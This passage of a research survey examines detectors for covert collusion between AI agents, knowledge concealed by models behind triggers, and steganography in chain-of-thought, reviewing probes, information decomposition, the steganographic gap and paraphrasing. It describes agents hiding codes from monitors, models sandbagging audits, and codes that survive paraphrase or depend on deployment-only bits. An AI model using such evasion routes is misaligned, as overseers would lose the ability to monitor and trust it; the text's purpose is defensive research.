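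*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a detector for collusion between agents that belong to different organisations, such as suppliers bidding for a contract. The overseer sees only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. The main signal is the mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as who won the round. A neural network estimates it across repeated runs. The detector also compares the link between agents and outcomes before and after shuffling the agents' identities. It combines these signals with statistics on wording, timing and tool use, and sets its threshold using runs without collusion.

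The design assumes that without collusion, an agent's output carries almost no information about the outcome. But in an honest auction a low bid is more likely to win, so the two are related in any working market. Setting the threshold on honest runs of the same market would partly correct for this. Nobody knows how well the detector performs, because the paper labels all its result figures as placeholders for future measurements.

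Ghanem also derives a limit on the share of colluding cases that any test of this kind can catch. If the KL divergence between honest and colluding behaviour is ε nats, a test with false alarm rate α can catch at most α + √(ε/2) of them. With a divergence of 0.005 nats and a 1% false alarm rate, the limit is 6%.

Denamganaï takes an experimental approach in the simulated market with the secret letters. If a message contains a code, its exact wording should matter to the intended partner but not to an outsider. The test, called partner-outsider positive listening, works on logged conversations:

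1. Take the prompt that the partner received, and replace the speaker's message with a paraphrase.
2. Sample several of the partner's replies to both versions, and sort them by whether the partner lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its asking price.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of replies are, from 0 if the actions are equally frequent in both to 1 if no action occurs in both.
4. Repeat this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the same role and public history but not the private instruction or notes.
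5. Correct both distances for ordinary randomness, and subtract the outsider's from the partner's.

The replay changes only the message, so shared inputs can't cause a false alarm as they do in recorded data. Denamganaï ran ten markets of three sellers and three buyers in each condition and replayed 40 trading hours. The hours in the table's last condition are split by whether the speaker's stated intention agreed with the code.

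| Market | Partner minus outsider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Joint bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Joint bonus and secret code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code and an intention that agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code and an intention that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

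The gap clearly separates the markets with a code from those without one. In the first experiment with the code, the gap came entirely from the partner, and paraphrasing had no measurable effect on the outsider. This test measures what the partner does with the message, whereas the steganographic gap measures what a reader can decode.

The conditions favoured the test, however. A script wrote the speaker's messages, the partner had explicit instructions for the code, and the paraphrases almost always changed the first letter. The test can't detect codes carried by meaning, because a paraphrase preserves them. It also can't detect sellers who cooperate only because they share a bonus. If a convention came from the model's training, the outsider would know it too, and the gap would shrink.

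*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that exchange internal states instead of text. Its monitor checks for unusual states and estimates how much the hidden communication changes an agent's choice of action. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a simulated auction, the monitor reached 0.993 when all the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones.

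### Tests based on activations

An overseer who runs all the agents can also look inside them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting collusion this way. In its core task, a committee of four agents votes for one of two options. In collusion runs, some of the agents have private instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning, while no agent in the control runs has either. There are 50 scenarios, each run both ways.

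A linear probe gives each agent a score for how much its activations resemble a colluder's. Rose and colleagues tried five ways of reaching a verdict on the group:

- the highest score of any agent
- the average of the top two scores minus the average of the other two
- a classifier that uses the spread and average of the scores
- the average similarity between the activations of each pair of agents
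- a classifier that reads the activations of all four agents side by side

On the core task, detection reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models tested. The researchers then applied the detectors to new tasks without retraining. In one of these, a blackjack game, an agent counts cards and hides the count in its table talk so that a partner knows how much to bet. The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00 on this task.

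Collusion was harder to detect in six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false alarm rate. The detectors also performed poorly when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such test, pairs of agents approved each other's work although they couldn't check it properly. The best AUROC was 0.73, and three of the five methods performed close to chance. Some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

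An overseer may have no labelled examples of a new tactic to train probes on. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) introduces a detector that doesn't need them. It translates each agent's activations into a weighted list of words that the model is disposed to say. It then scores each pair of agents by how much more strongly they share words with each other than with the rest of the group. The highest-scoring pair determines the run's score.

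Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders in the committee task had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on their lists, compared with 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions.

| NARCBench task | Probes trained on labels | Pair comparison without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Other tasks | 0.729 | 0.519 |

The figures are average AUROCs over four models. Molinari and Bettineschi attribute the failure on the other tasks partly to the agents' roles. If one agent is a developer and three are reviewers, even honest reviewers share words about reviewing that the developer doesn't use. This is the same kind of false alarm that shared inputs caused earlier, but it appears in the agents' activations instead of their actions.

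Shared instructions may also explain much of the probes' success. In NARCBench, every colluder has instructions to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe can score well by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that receive the same instructions along with a note that they have declined. The NARCBench probe did not distinguish these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on both groups separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 after the researchers removed the instructions from the agents' context.

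They also found that the timing of the test matters. NARCBench scores each committee after the vote, when a simple rule that only checks whether agents voted for the colluders' option reaches 0.990. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing. The vote is an effect of the collusion, so a monitor with access to it may be detecting the outcome instead of the plan.

The activations do seem to contain information about the decision itself. When agents with identical prompts could choose whether to join in, a probe trained on their choices reached 0.73 with the instructions removed. Used as an alarm before the vote, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the agents' weights rather than putting it in the prompts. Probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, although the probes may have detected some other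 trace of that training.

### A signal split across three agents

None of the studies reports a test on the kind of signal that PID was meant to find. Suppose agents A and B each make a random-looking binary choice, and agent C's next move is the XOR of the two. Any two of these three variables look unrelated. Without tests on such a signal, the last column of the table is inferred from how each method works.

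| Test | Dependence it measures | Effect of the XOR signal |
|---|---|---|
| Riedl, pairwise synergy | Synergy between two agents about their own next moves | Missed |
| Riedl, whole-minus-parts | Any order, minus redundancy | Weakly visible at best |
| Bonjour and colleagues | Pairwise | Missed if the overseer compares two players at a time |
| Ghanem, mutual information | Pairwise, between one output and one outcome | Missed, though timing or wording might give it away |
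| Denamganaï | Neither; the effect of one message on one listener | Visible if the paraphrase changes the hidden bit |
| Rose and colleagues, Mohsin and Rahman | Mostly neither; scores for single agents | Little direct effect, because the probes don't read the code |
| Molinari and Bettineschi | Pairwise, compared with outsiders | Code not detected, and a third colluder weakens the score |

The pairwise synergy test misses an XOR of agents A and B that determines C's move, because no pair supplies both the sources and the target. Testing A and B includes both sources, but the target contains only their own next moves. Testing A and C includes C's move in the target but leaves B out of the sources.

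The whole-minus-parts score can respond because it is computed over the whole group. Suppose the group has only these three agents, each move is 0 or 1, all other moves are random, and V is the sum of the moves. The score is then about 0.10 bits. In a group of ten, noise from the other agents' moves would lower the score, and any redundancy would lower it further.

The replay test succeeds because it is an experiment in which B's message stays the same, so changing A's hidden bit changes C's move. In recorded data, B's choice varies from round to round and hides A's influence on C. The overseer still has to pick C as the listener to test.

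Another problem with the pair comparison is that it treats the third colluder as an outsider. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is either on an agent's list or not. In a group of four agents, a word that only two colluders share gives that pair a score of 1. If three colluders share it, each pair among them scores only 0.5.

A PID test for this signal would use A's and B's choices as the sources and C's next move as the target, and it would find 1 bit of synergy. Ten agents give 360 combinations of two senders and one receiver, few enough to check them all if each choice has only a few possible values. But agents that only react to shared feedback can produce the same kind of synergy, so the overseer would still have to condition on that feedback or confirm the result with a replay.

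## Can they reveal knowledge that a model conceals?

Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to deny knowing the user's gender. A model that conceals knowledge in this way may still represent it in its activations, where an ordinary probe can find it. Concealment is harder to detect if the model splits the knowledge between components so that no single component reveals it, or if it uses the knowledge only when a prompt contains a trigger. Both cases can produce synergy, but so does a lot of ordinary computation.

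### Knowledge spread over components

Spreading knowledge across many components doesn't by itself make it much harder to detect. Suppose 101 components each match a yes/no fact 55% of the time, with independent errors. Each carries only 0.007 bits about the fact, but a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, and a linear probe can compute that vote by adding up the components. The knowledge is hidden from the probe only if addition doesn't recover it, as when one component contains the fact XORed with a random-looking bit in another.

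The concealed fact also has to vary. One of the models that Cywiński and colleagues released conceals a single keyword, such as "gold". The keyword never changes within that model, so its entropy is zero and no component can carry Shannon information about it. An auditor would need many models with different keywords. Another of their models is more convenient because its secret can change with every prompt. It follows a concealed instruction that the prompt contains in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

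### Knowledge behind a trigger

Suppose an auditor asks a model yes/no questions about a forbidden subject, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". The model answers correctly if the prompt contains a trigger, such as a password, and otherwise guesses. A share p of the prompts contains the trigger, regardless of the question. Let Q be the correct answer, T whether the trigger is present, and A the model's answer.

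With the trigger, Q determines A, which is 1 bit. Without it, Q says nothing about A. On average, then, I(Q;A|T) = p. The trigger alone carries no information about A, because "yes" and "no" are equally common with or without it, so the two sources together also carry p bits. Q alone carries very little if the trigger is rare, because the model is right in only (1 + p)/2 of cases. The synergy is the difference:

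Syn = p − I(Q;A)

The table adds two other ways to behave without the trigger: always giving the wrong answer, and always saying "I don't know".

| Prompts with trigger | Correct answers if it guesses | Synergy if it guesses | Synergy if it lies | Synergy if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.31 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.093 | 0.47 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.0099 | 0.081 | 0 to 0.01 |
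| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.0010 | 0.011 | 0 to 0.001 |

The lying model has the most synergy, but it is also the easiest to detect without measuring synergy. A model that nearly always gets yes/no questions wrong must know the answers, and with a 1% trigger its replies alone carry 0.92 bits of information about the truth. For the model that says "I don't know", the interaction information is exactly zero, while the synergy is zero under the BROJA definition and p under the MMI definition.

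Rare triggers are the realistic case. If an auditor tests the guessing model on 1,000 prompts, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of containing the trigger, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it and the estimated synergy is zero. Even the true value of 0.001 bits is less than the 0.003 bits that three unrelated binary variables can show by chance in a sample of this size. Synergy is an average over the test data, so it depends on how often the trigger appears there, even though the model conceals just as much knowledge in the last row as in the first.

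An auditor who knows the trigger can put it in half the prompts, but then the model answers the questions and there is no need to calculate anything. If the auditor doesn't know the trigger, they can't calculate T and are unlikely to find the trigger by accident. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² sequences of that length.

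When a prompt contains the trigger, it may be fairly easy to detect in the activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that information about language-switching triggers forms early in the Gaperon models, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Some of the attention heads involved also handle the target language in ordinary text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the features that detect the trigger differ from those that control the switch. A probe might therefore detect the trigger without a synergy measure, though these models switch languages rather than hide knowledge.

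### Following a masked message

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they trace information through the brain. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) model the brain as a network whose nodes send each other signals at each time step. The researcher picks a message M, such as the picture shown to a volunteer, and wants to know which connections carry information about M.

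A message M can be missed by the obvious test, which checks whether each connection's signal X satisfies I(M;X) > 0. Suppose one node sends M XOR Z, where Z is random noise, and another sends Z to the same destination, as with the encrypted bit and its key. The test then detects M nowhere in the network, but detects it again one step later.

Conditioning on one other connection solves this case, but not one where the signal is M XOR Z1 XOR Z2 and the two noise bits travel separately. Conditioning on all the other connections doesn't always work either. If the network sends M XOR Z twice, each copy adds nothing once the other is known. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that a connection carries information about M if there is some set of other connections at the same time step, possibly empty, whose signals X′ satisfy

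I(M;X|X′) > 0

They proved that this is true exactly when the connection carries information about M on its own or has synergy with some set of other connections. They also proved that if a node's output depends on M, an unbroken path of such connections leads to that node from one where M entered the network.

This method can require checking up to 524,288 sets per connection, even in a network with 20 connections. An overseer who only wants to know whether a layer contains the secret can run one test on all of the layer's connections together, because at least one of them carries information about M if and only if they jointly do. They need to check subsets only to find where the information is.

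Under this definition, even the connection carrying pure noise, Z, counts as carrying the message. M XOR Z and Z have the same statistical relationship with M, so no measure that only observes the signals at that step can tell them apart. The definition guarantees an unbroken path only if every connection is observed. If Z passes through an unrecorded node, the message can disappear again. These results are theoretical, supported by proofs and small constructed examples with noiseless recordings.

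### Discrimination hidden in combinations

Research on fairness has gone further in using PID to look for masked information. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a programming job advertisement shown only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If skill is independent of gender and both are evenly split, men and women see the advertisement equally often. The decision to show it (D) therefore carries no information about gender (Z), even though no skilled woman sees it.

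They define total disparity as I(Z;D,U), where U stands for the underlying factors that gender doesn't influence. The visible part is I(Z;D), and the rest is masked. In the advertisement example, where U is coding skill, all of the 1 bit of total disparity is masked.

Some disparity may be legally acceptable if it comes from a critical requirement of the job, C, such as a coding test. A natural measure of the remaining disparity is I(Z;D|C), the sum of the unique information that the decision D has about gender Z and the decision's synergy with the test. But this sum can be positive even when the decision is fair. Suppose the test score is Z + U, where U is ability, so the test favours one gender. If the employer corrects for this and hires on U alone, the decision no longer depends on gender, but someone who sees both the score and the decision can still work out the candidate's gender,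 so I(Z;D|C) is positive.

| Case | Critical feature | Decision | Unique information | Synergy | Depends on gender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | U | Z XOR U | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Corrected test score | Z + U | U | 0 | 0.5 | No |

Unique information fails to detect the discriminatory advertisement, and synergy wrongly flags the fair employer. Dutta and colleagues proved that no measure calculated only from observed data can have all six of the properties they want. Their measure has all six, but it requires a causal model of how the data arise. For each way of dividing the factors in U into two groups, Ua and Ub, they calculate the unique information that D and Ub have about Z and Ua relative to C. The measure is the smallest of these values, which is 1 bit for the advertisement and zero for the corrected score.

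They also applied simpler measures, based only on observed data, to artificial and real datasets. In *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) later used the redundancy between a decision and a single feature to identify possible sources of disparity in artificial admissions data. This redundancy can't exceed I(Z;D), so it would be zero for the advertisement.

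The same limitation applies if Z is a model's secret and D is its behaviour. To show that the secret influences the behaviour, the auditor has to change the secret and keep everything else fixed.

### How much synergy is normal

A search for synergy inside a language model will find it whether or not the model is concealing knowledge. The most detailed measurements come from *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. They ran 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to short stories, through models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they did the same for experts, the specialised blocks from which the model selects for each token.

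They then took two heads at a time and decomposed the information that the heads' current activity carries about their joint activity at the next token. At each of the two steps, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 16 combinations. The study counted information as synergy only if it was synergistic at both steps, and as redundancy only if it was redundant at both. It ranked each head by its average synergy and by its average redundancy with all the others, and subtracted one rank from the other.

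The high synergy of the middle layers described earlier appeared in every model, while the early and late layers ranked as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has published snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually.

The ranking also predicted which heads most affected the model's output. When the researchers switched off heads from most to least synergistic, the model's token probabilities changed more than when they used a random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on competition mathematics more than adding it to a random quarter, and noise in the redundant heads did the least damage. The researchers also trained only half of a small model's heads by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training the synergistic half gave the best results, but the choice of heads made no significant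 difference when the model learned from worked examples instead. An overseer therefore can't remove the most synergistic heads as a precaution against hidden channels without risking the model's performance.

The amounts of synergy are less certain than the importance of these heads. The study's methods section gives I_min as the redundancy measure, while Riedl and Rosas describe the measure as MMI. Both measures produce the same false alarm as in System 2. Two unrelated bits that each repeat their last value would score 2 bits of persistent synergy, with positive and negative amounts cancelling out in the other parts. Heads whose activity changes slowly could therefore look synergistic without combining anything. The pattern is absent early in training, but that doesn't rule this out, because training may also change how steady the heads are.

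These scores also don't measure information about a particular secret, because their target is the heads' own future activity. Recording only the length of an output discards its direction, so the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) look the same, even though the difference between them could encode a secret.

Synergy also varies with the task. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* studied models that read both text and images. Reasoning about a picture tended to require high synergy between the image and the text, while answering questions that tested expert knowledge relied more on the text alone. One model might therefore score higher than another only because it received harder questions. Because high synergy is a sign of ordinary integration, a detector needs a baseline from a comparable model without the secret, given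 the same tasks and prompts.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested PID on models trained to keep a secret. The models that Cywiński and colleagues released would be a good starting point, especially the one that follows an encoded instruction. Researchers could let a coin toss decide which of two instructions each prompt contains, which makes the secret exactly 1 bit and independent of everything else in the prompt. They could then train three versions of the same model:

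- **Open:** It follows the instruction and admits this when asked.
- **Denying:** It follows the instruction and denies having one.
- **Masked:** It also denies having one, and its training penalises any single component from which a probe can read the secret.

The researchers would run all three on the same 10,000 prompts and record the activity of many components, compressed to a few categories each. They could then calculate the range of possible synergy values for each pair of components, with the secret as the target and the two components as the sources. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs, so they would need to select pairs using some of the prompts and confirm the results on others.

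If the theory is right and the mask involves only two components, the masked version should have pairs of components with much more synergy about the secret than the open or denying version. The denying version might look just like the open one, since a model can refuse to state a fact without changing how it represents it. The researchers should also train a nonlinear probe on the same pairs. If the probe identifies the masked version equally well, the decomposition adds nothing as a detector. If neither method finds anything, the secret may be split among three or more components, or the compression may have destroyed it.

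A similar experiment could test concealment behind a trigger. The researchers would train one model to answer certain questions only after a password, and a control model to ignore the password. They could then lower the share of prompts containing the password from 50% to 0.1% and record the share at which the difference in synergy between the two models can no longer be distinguished from noise.

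## Are tests of what a reader can decode better detectors?

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a message, so PID can classify a message as open even when no real monitor could read it. An overseer can instead test directly how much information different readers can decode from the same text.

### When a short key hides a long text

The argument that a well-hidden message must be synergy depends on the key having at least as much entropy as the secret, but practical ciphers use much shorter keys. Suppose someone encrypts an English text with a random 128-bit key. A random letter carries log₂(26) = 4.7 bits, but each letter of English text carries only about 1.5 because English is predictable. So only about one in 2^(3.2n) strings of n letters is readable English. A codebreaker who tried all 2¹²⁸ keys would get the true text from the right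 key and about 2^(128 − 3.2n) other readable texts from wrong ones.

The exponent reaches zero at 40 letters, a length Shannon called the unicity distance. With a few more letters, only the true text is left. The ciphertext alone then determines the text, so the key adds no information and the synergy disappears. The table gives approximate amounts in bits.

| Letters | Information in the text | Unique to the ciphertext | Synergy with the key |
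|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 45 | 13 | 32 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

PID therefore puts a 1,000-letter secret in the same category as a message that needs no key, even though a codebreaker testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every key. Arithmetic problems caused the same kind of failure, because the question already determined the answer and the chain of thought could add no information about it.

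### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a limited one. They start from a set of predictors V, which could be all linear probes or everything a certain language model can do with a prompt. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set:

H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f(Y|X))

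Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the predictor can use X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The set must include predictors that ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If the set contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

For a reader limited to linear probes, an encrypted bit and its key together carry no usable information about the secret, because addition can't undo the XOR. If the reader is given the XOR of the two instead, it has 1 bit of usable information. Computation can create usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues also show that limiting the readers makes reliable estimates possible even for data with many dimensions.

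*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* generalises the definition of usable information. Probabilities from different language models are hard to compare, so it lets the overseer score answers with any measure of success, such as accuracy. Usable information is then how much the reader's best achievable score improves when the reader also has the text.

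### The steganographic gap

A hidden message should help a reader who knows the code more than one who doesn't. The steganographic gap measures this difference:

1. Record a text from the suspected model, such as its chain of thought.
2. Choose an auditing task that has known answers and that the hidden content might help with.
3. Give the task to the receiver, a reader that may know the code, once with the text and once without it. The improvement in its score is the receiver's gain.
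4. Do the same with the sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code.
5. Subtract the sentinel's gain from the receiver's. Dividing the result by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is 1 if the text helps only the receiver.

The model that writes a chain of thought is also its receiver, so the overseer needs access to that model but not to the key. In the basic test, both readers must answer immediately, which makes them rely on the text instead of their own reasoning. The test compares the readers with each other instead of comparing the text with ordinary text, so it can work even against perfectly secure steganography. The gap between the readers measures how useful the hidden content is, whatever its length, so a long message produces no gap if it is useless and a single decisive bit can produce a large one.

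### Tests with ciphers and codewords

The researchers tested the gap on codes they had planted. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote its reasoning on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and puzzles about whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips. They spelled out the numbers as words and encrypted a varying share of the words with Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. To simulate perfect decoding, they gave the receiver the original text, while a second copy of the same model got the encrypted version.

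With half the words encrypted, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy on GSM8K from 32% to 91%, a gain of 59 percentage points, and the sentinel's from 32% to 67%, a gain of 35 points. The gap was therefore 24 points, and the normalised gap was 0.41. On all three question sets, the normalised gap rose from about 0 with no encryption to 1 with every word encrypted.

In the second experiment, the models produced the code themselves. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on the coin puzzles. One reasoned in plain words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When the plain version was the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.70 for the version with two codewords and 0.92 for the version with four. The gap was close to zero whenever the receiver and the sentinel were the same model.

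In the third and most realistic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. They then had it write programs with a backdoor that a secret input activates. The auditing task was to find that input from the encrypted reasoning.

| Training examples | Fine-tuned model finds it | GPT-4.1 finds it | GPT-5 finds it | Normalised gap, GPT-4.1 | Normalised gap, GPT-5 |
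|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 52% | 33% | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 81% | 74% | 42% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 87% | 46% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 87% | 80% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that the gap grows with training, but the last row is hard to interpret. The normalised gap for GPT-5 reached its maximum when the fine-tuned model could rarely find the secret, even though the gap in percentage points fell from 56 to 24. GPT-5 also often returned an empty reply to encrypted text, possibly because of its safety training, so its large gaps partly measure refusal rather than inability to decode. Without a key, GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the fine-tuned model. It may have helped that the cipher left digits unchanged, since the secret inputs shown as examples consist largely of numbers.

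In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones. The original, untrained model served as the sentinel. Both readers predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy, and the gap was not positive. This is the intended result, because anyone can read the tone. An overseer concerned about discrimination would need another test to catch it.

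### Using the gap to remove a code

A better sentinel should narrow the gap. When the researchers had the sentinel reason for longer about a text containing "Sun" and "Moon", it worked out the codewords more often and the gap narrowed.

They also trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without lowering the receiver's accuracy. It learned to translate the four codewords back into heads and tails. The sentinel's gain from the text rose from 4 to 48 percentage points, the receiver's gain stayed at 51 points, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's answers left the normalised gap at 0.91. But they had warned the successful paraphraser about possible codewords in its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would find a subtler code.

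### Paraphrasing as a test

An overseer can also paraphrase a text and check whether it becomes less useful. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase answers with hidden messages. When GPT-3.5 had the question and kept only what was relevant to it, the paraphrasing removed almost all the hidden information. But it also measurably lowered the quality of answers with no hidden message, so a drop in performance can be a false alarm.

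Anthropic has used a version of this test on its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anthropic collects the tested model's reasoning and has another model paraphrase it. Anthropic then trains one copy of an earlier version of the tested model on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the paraphrases performs worse, the original reasoning may have contained a code.

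To test whether paraphrasing reliably removes codes, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B to hide an applicant's nationality in a loan summary in six ways. Nationality determined the correct decision, and the financial facts alone allowed only about 70% accuracy. Before paraphrasing, a reader trained on the code was right every time. The table shows the reader's accuracy after a mild and an aggressive paraphrase, and the steganographic gap on the original summaries.

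| What carries the code | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 |
| Numbers or dashes in lists | 96% | 74% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 48 |
| Positive or negative reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 |

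Mild paraphrasing fully removed only one code. Aggressive paraphrasing disrupted the first four codes but also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries it rewrote. In one case, it changed annual expenses to monthly ones, which made them 12 times as large. As expected, neither version removed the codes carried by meaning. If paraphrasing doesn't change performance, there may be no code, or the code may have survived. If performance drops, paraphrasing may have removed either a code or useful content.

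The gap was positive for all six codes, but not all of it came from the code. The sentinel had learned from summaries in a different style, which made it less accurate on the summaries with coded headings. When it rewrote those summaries in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so about 17 of the gap's 52 points came from the unfamiliar style. An innocent text in an unusual style could produce a gap for the same reason.

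### What the gap can miss

The result depends on the auditing task. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a sentence about being tested into half of the MMLU-Pro reasoning texts, then encrypted the words but not the numbers and formulas. With all the words encrypted, the gap was 2.5 percentage points when the task was to answer the question, but 37 points when it was to tell whether the text mentioned a test.

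The researchers prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, a sender can hide a message that produces no gap on any of them. They argue that such a message must be useless for every task on the list, so an overseer can reduce what the sender is able to hide by adding tasks based on real threats. An overseer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding still has to guess which tasks to include, just as they would have to guess which labels to use for a probe.

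The test can also miss a message if the audit leaves out part of the context. Suppose the message is the correct answer XORed with a random bit that the model will see only in deployment. During the audit, even a receiver that decodes the message gets no information about the answer, so the gap is zero. In deployment, the model combines the message with the missing bit and recovers the answer. The test also misses a message that the receiver acts on only after the audit.

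A model might deliberately do badly on the auditing task to close the gap. The researchers argue that this would be difficult, because a model that ignored its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious. It would have to perform about as well as the sentinel, and the auditor can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

The choice of readers can cause both false alarms and missed codes. Suppose a text is a noisy measurement of a yes/no fact and contains no code. A receiver that can interpret it is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always answers "yes" is right 50% of the time, so there is a gap of 19 points. Conversely, a weak sentinel can gain more from a text because it starts from a lower score, and this can hide a code. When the small Qwen2.5-3B was the sentinel on GSM8K, the gap was still slightly negative with a quarter of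 the words encrypted.

The researchers suggest trying several sentinels and treating a gap as stronger evidence if it persists with capable ones. But in their cipher experiment, GPT-5 produced much larger gaps than GPT-4.1, so a more capable model isn't always a better sentinel. An overseer should first check that the sentinel attempts the task and can use an ordinary text in the same style.

### Four kinds of detector

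| Method | What the defender must know | What it misses | Typical false alarm | Tested on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID estimates | The target and both sources, such as the text and the key, in many samples | Long texts with short keys; reasoning when the question determines the answer; codes in features nobody measured | Ordinary language, reasoning or teamwork that combines information | On reasoning steps, attention heads and groups of agents, but not on hidden messages |
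| Probes | The model's activations and labelled examples of the secret | Secrets nobody thought to label; combinations the probe can't compute | Harmless training or instructions that leave similar traces | Yes, on planted secrets and colluding agents |
| Steganographic gap | A relevant task with answers, and two comparable readers of which only one may know the code | Content that doesn't help with the task; delayed effects; deliberate underperformance | A receiver that is more capable or more used to the style | Yes, on planted ciphers, codewords and style codes |
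| Paraphrasing | A task, and a paraphraser that preserves meaning | Codes carried by meaning or by features the paraphraser keeps | Damage to useful content | Yes, on planted codes and in Anthropic's checks of its own models |

For a suspicious chain of thought, the gap's requirements are the easiest to meet, because the overseer already has the receiver and often has a task with known answers. However, none of the gap experiments measured how often the test flags models with no hidden channel in a large and varied sample, so its false alarm rate in real use is unknown.

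### Decomposing usable information

The gap is closely related to synergy. Suppose the receiver and the sentinel are both ideal readers who differ only in that the receiver has the key K, and score them by the logarithm of the probability they give the right answer. The text Z then gives the receiver I(Y;Z|K) bits about the target Y and the sentinel I(Y;Z) bits. By the chain rule, the gap is

I(Y;Z|K) − I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z,K) − I(Y;Z) − I(Y;K)

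The right-hand side is the interaction information, which is synergy minus redundancy. With real readers, the gap is therefore a version of interaction information based on what those readers can use, and redundancy can still cancel synergy.

In System 1 from the comparison of definitions, the receiver already knows a public fact A and a key bit, and the text contains A and an encrypted bit B. If the task is to name both A and B, the receiver learns 1 new bit from the text, B, and the sentinel also learns 1, A. The gap is therefore zero even though B is hidden. The overseer can avoid this by telling the sentinel A in advance or by asking only about B.

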